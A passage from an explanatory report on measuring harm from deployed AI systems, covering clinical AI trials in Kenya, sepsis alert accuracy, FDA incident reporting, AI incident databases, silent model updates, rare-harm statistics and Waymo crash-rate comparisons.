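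Even this result appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A hospital that buys screening software today will probably get a newer version than the one the researchers tested.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, it ran silently so that researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

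*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

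Running the tool silently for clinicians who couldn't see its warnings showed that the visible warnings made little difference at first. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then fixed some technical problems, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% for the rest.

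Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients gave no answer.

Both kinds of measure had weaknesses. The doctors rated written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The doctors also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error.

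The researchers asked patients whether they had gone elsewhere for care. Of those who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% had done so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been satisfied because they got medicine, whether or not they needed it. If Penda had used this outcome to measure harm, inappropriate prescribing would have looked less harmful than appropriate prescribing.

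A separate trial in 2025 focused on what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The researchers lost contact with only about 1% of patients, so missing answers were a much smaller problem than in the earlier study.

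Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no significant change in patient outcomes. Its estimates range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

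The clinicians' recorded decisions improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the trial found no significant difference in specific decisions, such as correct antibiotic use for patients with a fever.

Better decisions may still help patients, but by too little for this trial to detect. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers expected, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and may have shared ideas. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. They also expect newer models to perform better than GPT-4o.

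Individual stories are easier to find than outcome rates. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician who heard an unusual sound in a baby's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The tool may well have changed the child's life, but a single story with no comparison group doesn't show how often the tool helps, makes no difference or misleads clinicians.

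### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

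Much of the disagreement was about how to define the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but argues that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

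Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on clinical criteria and adjusted to each hospital's own data. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

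The model's error rate therefore fell, but the researchers did not design the study to measure whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version.

Studies of other sepsis alerts have counted deaths, often with weak comparisons. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* (2017) compared patients at one hospital before and after it introduced an alert and then a specialist response team. The odds of death were 29% lower once both were in place. Because the hospital made two changes, the study can't show how much the alert contributed. The patients staff identified as having sepsis were also less ill than before.

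That shift can lower a death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital used to identify 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 died. An alert now finds 50 milder cases that staff used to miss, and two of those patients die. The death rate among identified patients falls from 20% to about 15%, but the same 22 people would have died without the alert. The 2017 study adjusted for differences between patients, but it could adjust only for those the hospital recorded.

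A study of another alert, TREWS, compared patients treated at the same time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But staff decided which alerts to confirm quickly, so those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review, describes a smaller, randomised trial with 598 sepsis patients in one emergency department. An alert to clinicians and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days also rose, from 22.5 to 24.1.

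Epic's customers could still produce evidence of this kind. More than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025. An organisation with several hospitals could switch them to the new version in random order and compare deaths among all patients admitted, including those neither version flagged.

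## Finding harm after release through logs, complaints and incident reports

Trials like the ones in Sweden and Kenya are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for research on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For most other systems, evidence of harm has to come from everyday records or from people who report a problem:

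| Source | What it catches | What it misses | Who usually holds it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled logs, read by people or graders | What the system did, even if nobody complained | What happened to the person afterwards | Provider, sometimes deployer | Hours to weeks |
| User complaints | Problems that users notice and blame on the system | Harm that users don't notice or trace to the system | Deployer or provider | Days to weeks |
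| Staff overrides | Outputs that staff rejected | Errors that staff accepted | Deployer | Almost none |
| Appeals | Wrong decisions that people contested | People who gave up or didn't know they could appeal | Deployer, courts and tribunals | Weeks to months |
| Mandatory incident reports | Serious single events | Minor harms, and patterns visible only across many people | Manufacturers and regulators | A month or more |
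| Press-based databases | Dramatic public failures | Slow harms and faults fixed quietly | Anyone | Days to months |
| Follow-up of affected people | Harm that nobody reported | People who don't answer | Deployer or researchers | Weeks to years |

### What logs show about people in crisis

A random sample of logs comes with its own exposure, because the organisation knows how many conversations it sampled from. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations to publish rates of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

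| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the state users seemed to be in, not how often ChatGPT caused harm. They would include both a person whom ChatGPT guided to a helpline and a person whom it made worse. They also lack a comparison, such as how many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT.

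OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common. But it didn't give the starting rate in real use, so readers can't work out how many such replies remained.

The rates are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. To catch more of the real cases, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms. Researchers can partly correct for these by checking a sample. Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable.

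OpenAI's later posts don't update the rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) raised that to more than one billion in September and introduced a new pre-deployment test. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 2025 rate, multiplying it by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. The same calculation with a billion users gives 1.5 million, but this doesn't show whether crises have become more or less common among users.

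Privacy limits what a provider can sample. OpenAI's forecasts, for example, left out temporary chats and users who had opted out of data use. If people choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations, the sample will understate harm. Automated graders reduce the need for staff to read private chats, but they make mistakes. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says its safeguards sometimes failed to block content because a classifier had underestimated its severity. A grader with the same weakness would miss those failures in the logs.

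Even a complete log usually ends before the outcome. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her family and therapist hadn't known she was suicidal. Her best friend found the conversations on her laptop months after her death. The conversations alone don't show whether the chatbot made her death more or less likely. In such cases, the provider may have the full conversation but never learn that the user died, and the family may never see the conversation.

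### Complaints, overrides and appeals

Complaints can arrive early, as HMRC's phone calls did, but only if people realise something went wrong. That can be hard even for professionals. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people, most of whom worked in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they can't be turned into an error rate for AI outputs.

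Many people who notice a problem don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals about medical devices of all kinds. About 45% had encountered an adverse event, meaning a harmful or potentially harmful incident, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from slightly different sets of surveys, and results varied widely from survey to survey.

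ECRI has run a confidential reporting service for devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it expanded the service to cover AI errors and near misses. It also plans to work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

Software can record overrides automatically, so no one has to file a report. But overrides are hard to interpret. If the benefits office's reviewers overrule only 2% of flags, the tool may be very accurate or the reviewers may trust it too much. Staff may also ignore a tool without formally overruling it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of emergency doctors who find a triage tool useless and stop looking at it. The doctors don't think of this as a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer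 nor the regulator hears about it.

Appeals are more informative about individual cases, because someone re-examines the decision. Suppose the benefits office flags 4,000 claims and wrongly stops payment on 1,000 of them. If 100 of those claimants appeal and 80 win, the office has a record of 80 mistakes, or 2% of flags, when the true figure is 25%. The office can't work out the true figure from the 80% success rate among appeals either, because it doesn't know how many of the people who never appealed had a good case. Those who never appealed may include the people least able to cope with a lost payment.

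### AI in medical-device reports

US medical device manufacturers have had to report incidents to the FDA for decades. They generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but in its own breakdown the four most-reported product types make up only 82%. The most-reported products may have more users, or manufacturers that report more diligently, so the reports don't show that these products are unusually dangerous.

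None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Of the AI reports, 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and according to both, the device was not to blame.

Some AI failures can't appear in incident reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Someone can see the fault only by comparing all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

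Researchers also struggle to find the reports that involve AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes screening records by hand because the naming system for devices has no AI-specific codes. This may be one reason published counts differ so much. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 of about 690 devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* used a longer list of devices and found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. Only about 115 of these mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and many of the others may have had nothing to do with AI.

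A lack of reports is not good evidence of safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's MAUDE database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826 of them, but 22 of those 826 had been recalled, about half of the 43 recalls in the study. Some reports may exist under names that the search missed, and a recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

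Reports often arrive late, too. MedTech Dive describes a study of about 4.4 million reports on all kinds of medical devices from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time and 13.6% (about 600,000) late, including 9.1% that took more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but that figure appears to include the reports without usable dates.

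Medical device manufacturers may sometimes combine many events in one summary report. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) reports that 55% of the 6,308 summary reports filed between July 2019 and June 2025 missed the deadline. Mistakes on the forms also left 11,902 events out of the count. The FDA is moving to a new system that will publish reports in real time, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*, but faster publication won't help if manufacturers file late.

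### Why more reports may not mean more harm

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

A rise in reports could have several causes. Reuters describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the device's first three years or so on the market, before AI was added. It received at least 100 in the roughly four years afterwards, and these described at least 10 injured patients. The rate rose roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 reports a year to 25.

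If surgeons used TruDi three times as often as before, and reported three times as large a share of problems, reports would rise ninefold with no change in the harm rate. If use and reporting stayed the same, each operation would have become nine times as risky. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, so the reports can't show whether the harm rate changed. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. Two patients who had strokes allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed.

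A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Reports may double at a hospital that makes reporting easier, even as its patients become safer, and another hospital may have the lowest count because its staff have given up on reporting.

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, found no overall estimate of AI-related harm that used a denominator. Deployers are best placed to supply one, because they know how many patients or claimants their systems handled. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) says the most direct route is to partner with deployers and use their private audit data. It also recommends recording near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before they took effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for recording near misses, while the systems for health-care AI are less standardised.

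Researchers without a deployer's data can try to estimate the missing terms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines incident counts with a rough measure of exposure and a correction for reporting delays. It also uses Google search trends to help separate a rise in risk from a rise in public attention. Such estimates will be unreliable if the exposure figures are inaccurate.

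### The study of 480 public incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures, drawn mostly from news reports. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident gets in only if the harm is detectable, someone recognises it as an AI failure, a record survives, someone discloses it, the database picks up the report, and the report is judged relevant. If half of the remaining incidents met each of these six conditions in turn, fewer than 2% of all incidents would reach the database.

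Public incident databases are much more likely to record a dramatic harm to an English-speaking user of a famous chatbot than a slow harm to someone with no access to journalists. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public collections. It warns that gradual harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a reportable event. None of the records contained a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

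Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI produces more reports, but individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is the larger effect.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used this database to examine whether organisations were monitoring their systems when something went wrong. They narrowed 1,365 records to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, then used automated text analysis to look for public evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act. They found none for 77.1% of the incidents. Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders revealed the rest.

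Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents (21 of 24) as at least partly compliant with Article 72, but only 5.3% of the rest (24 of 456). They call internal monitoring a strong indicator of better compliance and say it plausibly contributes directly to it.

The comparison is partly circular. The researchers judged compliance with Article 72 by how the incident was detected and whether the reports contained words related to monitoring, so internal detection itself helped an incident count as compliant. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but a significance test can't detect this circularity.

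The keyword search can also give different results for companies with equally good monitoring teams. Suppose one team finds a fault and its company announces it, while at another company a journalist publishes the story an hour before the team finishes its checks. The journalist has no reason to mention the team, so the search may find no sign of monitoring at the second company. Mumtaz and colleagues describe their coding as a search for public evidence rather than a legal judgment, which was hardly possible before Article 72 formally applied in August 2026. They leave checking the coding against expert assessments to future research.

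They also found a gap under NIST's voluntary framework, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed at least moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others. This is weak confirmation, because it relies on the same news reports and similar keywords.

Quietly fixed faults distort the results further, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. If companies found 1,000 faults themselves and fixed 990 before anyone outside noticed, while outsiders found another 190, the database would contain 200 incidents. Only 5% of them would have been detected internally, the same share as in the study, even though the companies had found 84% of all the faults. The study's 24 internally detected incidents may also come from unusually open organisations.

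The study is better evidence about what gets reported than about whether AI systems were monitored. When an AI failure becomes news, the reports seldom show that anyone was monitoring the system, and an outsider can't tell whether there was no monitoring or nobody wrote about it.

### When the model changes without notice

A trend in complaints or errors is hard to interpret if the system changed over the same period. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience but that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The provider might alter the model, its standing instructions, a safety filter or the rule for choosing which model answers a request.

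One assessment scored nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered version names, and eight kept public release notes. But only two flagged safety-relevant changes in those notes, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report. Seven also ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version of the model it used.

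A developer can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. It listed these updates in its release notes, but a deployer that recorded only the name would have treated all ten as one system.

One researcher assigned the scores and a second checked the evidence. The scores cover only what is publicly visible. They show that outsiders would often be unable to detect a silent update, but they don't measure how often providers make one. Outsiders who test for changes may also face legal obstacles, because six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

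Suppose a hospital's note-writing tool makes 20 serious errors per 10,000 notes in March and 10 in April. The hospital may credit its staff training when the supplier has switched to a better model, or it may miss that the training made things worse. To avoid such mistakes, it can use a fixed version where the supplier offers one and save the version name with every note. It can also run the same 100 old consultations through the tool each week. If the results shift by more than the usual random variation, the system has probably changed.

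The provider's figures may not apply to the hospital even when the model's name matches. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's direct service doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. Providers could make versions easier to verify by labeling each one with a code calculated from its contents, as Abraham and Bucknall found the hosting company Replicate already does. An evaluator can then use the code to check later that nothing has changed.

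### Following up the people affected

Following up a random sample of people can reveal harm that no log, complaint or report contains. Six weeks after each decision, the benefits office could phone 300 claimants whose payments it stopped and 300 whose claims the tool didn't flag, and ask whether they had missed rent or borrowed money. It could then compare their answers with its payment records. The second group serves as a comparison, although flagged claimants may differ from the others in ways that also affect their finances.

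The people harmed most may be the hardest to reach. But the second Kenyan trial showed that a low response rate is avoidable.

The follow-up also needs information from the software company, because the office may not know which version of the tool scored each claim. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect such records, but until then the office's contract with the company could require the two to exchange them. The company would send the version and score for each claim and notice of any change, and the office would report the number of wrong flags and the harm that followed. A case number would be enough to link the two sets of records, so neither would need to share claimants' names.

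## Estimating how often a rare harm occurs

If the benefits office phones 300 claimants whose payments it stopped, it may well find that none has been evicted. Evictions could still be happening, because most samples of 300 will miss a harm that affects one claimant in 500. The rarer the harm, the more cases an organisation has to check before it can estimate a rate or be reassured by finding nothing.

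### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the true rate of a harm is *p* and the office checks *n* cases at random. The chance that it sees no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If none of 300 claimants was evicted, the upper bound on the eviction rate is 3/300, or 1%. The office flags 4,000 claims a year, so finding no evictions in the sample is consistent with up to 40 a year.

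By the same rule, finding no harm in 100,000 cases rules out only rates above 3 per 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll give this figure for their sample of about 100,000 public conversations. Williams and colleagues used it as their detection threshold when they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT. If a billion people each received one reply a week, a behaviour just under that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times a week.

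The estimated rate is also imprecise when a sample contains some cases of the harm. Ten cases in 100,000 conversations give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 per 100,000. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so 100,000 conversations from 500 heavy users are weaker evidence than 100,000 conversations from 100,000 different people.

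### When the grader makes mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that someone recognises every harm. In practice, AI graders do most of the checking, and they miss real cases and raise false alarms.

Suppose a behaviour's true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, which is typical of the behaviours that OpenAI tries to forecast. Suppose also that a grader flags 80% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). In 100,000 replies, the grader catches 8 of the 10 real cases. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,990, which is about 100 false alarms, so 8 of its roughly 108 flags are real.

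Epidemiologists, who have the same problem with medical tests, correct the observed rate like this:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the estimate is (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00008 ÷ 0.799, which recovers the 10 per 100,000. The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator corrects for the cases the grader missed.

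The weak point is the subtraction, because 108 and 100 are so close together. The table shows what happens to the estimate if the grader's specificity is really 99.90% but the organisation assumes something slightly different:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −2.5, which is impossible |
| 99.90% | 10 |
| 99.91% | 22.5 |
| 99.95% | 72.5 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the specificity can more than double the estimate or push it below zero. Assuming a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80% has a much smaller effect, raising the estimate from 10 to 11.4 per 100,000. To measure the specificity to within 0.01 points, people would have to check roughly 380,000 harmless replies, nearly four times the original sample. Even then, the number of false alarms varies by chance, so 108 flags would be compatible with any true rate from zero to about 35 per 100,000.

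It takes far less work to have people read the 108 flagged replies and discard the false alarms. That leaves 8 real cases, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 10 again, now with an interval of about 4 to 20. The organisation still needs to know the sensitivity. It can estimate this by testing the grader on known cases, although these may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found.

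False alarms can hide a change in the true rate even when the same grader is used before and after. If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20, the flags rise only from 108 to 116. Williams and colleagues describe their own graders as validated but possibly imperfect. False alarms can't have been common for the rarest behaviours in their simulations. The grader for calculator hacking flagged only 1.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about that. The grader for fabricated facts flagged 322 per 100,000 in real use, so it could have raised many more false alarms.

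### How many cases it takes to notice a change

An organisation that compares two periods of equal size needs roughly this many cases in each:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of declaring a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power).

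| Change in the rate per 100,000 | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 785,000 |
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 |
| 100 to 200 | 23,500 |
| 200 to 400 | 11,700 |

These figures hold only if someone detects every harm and raises no false alarms. If the grader described above does the detecting and nobody checks its flags, the 235,000 rises to about 2.75 million.

The benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year and forecast 200 wrong flags per 100,000. It could notice a doubling of wrong flags by comparing about six weeks before a change with six weeks after. If evictions occur at 10 per 100,000 claims, it would need more than two years of data on each side of the change to notice a doubling, and the supplier will probably have updated the tool several times by then. For an equally rare harm, a clinic with 20,000 visits a year would need almost 12 years on each side. A small deployer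 therefore can't monitor such a rare harm on its own. It can count a more common harm that comes earlier, such as weeks without payment, and investigate each serious case.

A clinic can also pool its data with others. Twelve clinics of that size together have 240,000 visits a year, enough to detect the doubling by comparing one year with the next. They would all need to define the harm in the same way, count every visit and record which version of the tool they used. They should also check each clinic's rate, because pooling can hide a clinic with a high one. If eleven clinics have a rate of 10 per 100,000 and one has a rate of 100, the pooled rate is only 17.5.

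Targeted sampling concentrates reviews where harm is most likely. Suppose 8 of the 10 evictions occur among 5,000 claimants who have no other income. Reviewing those 5,000 cases would find all 8, whereas a random 5,000 would usually contain one at most. But the office must also sample the other 95,000 claimants to estimate the overall rate. If it checks 10,000 of them and finds no evictions, by the 3/*n* rule there could still be up to 28 among the 95,000. Targeting reduces only the reviewing time; the office must still wait for enough evictions to occur, though pooling shortens that wait.

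### Robotaxis: miles, crashes and human drivers

Robotaxis are unusual because there is data on exposure, outcomes and a comparison group. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

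Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the human benchmarks for crashes with any injury, a serious injury or death, and an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

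Waymo's public data now covers 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes, approximate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 82% lower (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 82% lower (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 95% lower (85% to 99%) |

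The crash counts follow from Waymo's published differences, and the intervals follow from those counts if the human benchmark is treated as exact. Ignoring chance variation in the benchmark is reasonable because people drive billions of miles in these cities. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming this, and marks the others as unknown. With only three crashes counted, two more confirmed ones would change the 95% to about 91%.

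### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.

Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Based on a federal estimate, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would be roughly 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

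The human crash rate must also count vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure would make Waymo look much worse.

A rate can also mislead when its incident count and its exposure measure don't cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper advises caution with this comparison because its incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while its miles came from California alone.

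The human crash rate used as the benchmark varies more between cities than Waymo's does. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city. As a result, the percentage by which Waymo's rate is lower ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and the overall figure of 82% depends partly on where Waymo drives.

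Raw crash counts can rise even when crashes per mile fall. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 by early October 2026. But Waymo drove only about 5 million driverless miles there in 2024, compared with about 62 million from January 2025 to June 2026. Crashes of all kinds therefore fell from roughly 14 per million miles to less than 7. Part of that fall may be due to a change in reporting, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025.

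### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, adjusted the robotaxi crash count instead of raising the human crash rate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymos with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

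That gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The gap was smaller in San Francisco (35%), and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was about the same as the human one.

Some crash types were too rare to compare reliably with human driving. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the risk to cyclists could have been much lower or much higher than with human drivers. Waymo's newer data covers more than five times the miles and includes 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human benchmark rate.

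Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for the mileage and could not calculate a rate for any other company. They found 41 comparable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but no usable mileage to divide them by. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares each company's mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. This can show that a company has an unusually large share of rear-end collisions, for example. But a company with twice as many crashes of every type per mile as another would have the same mix, so the method can't show how safe a company's cars are.

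### What critics object to

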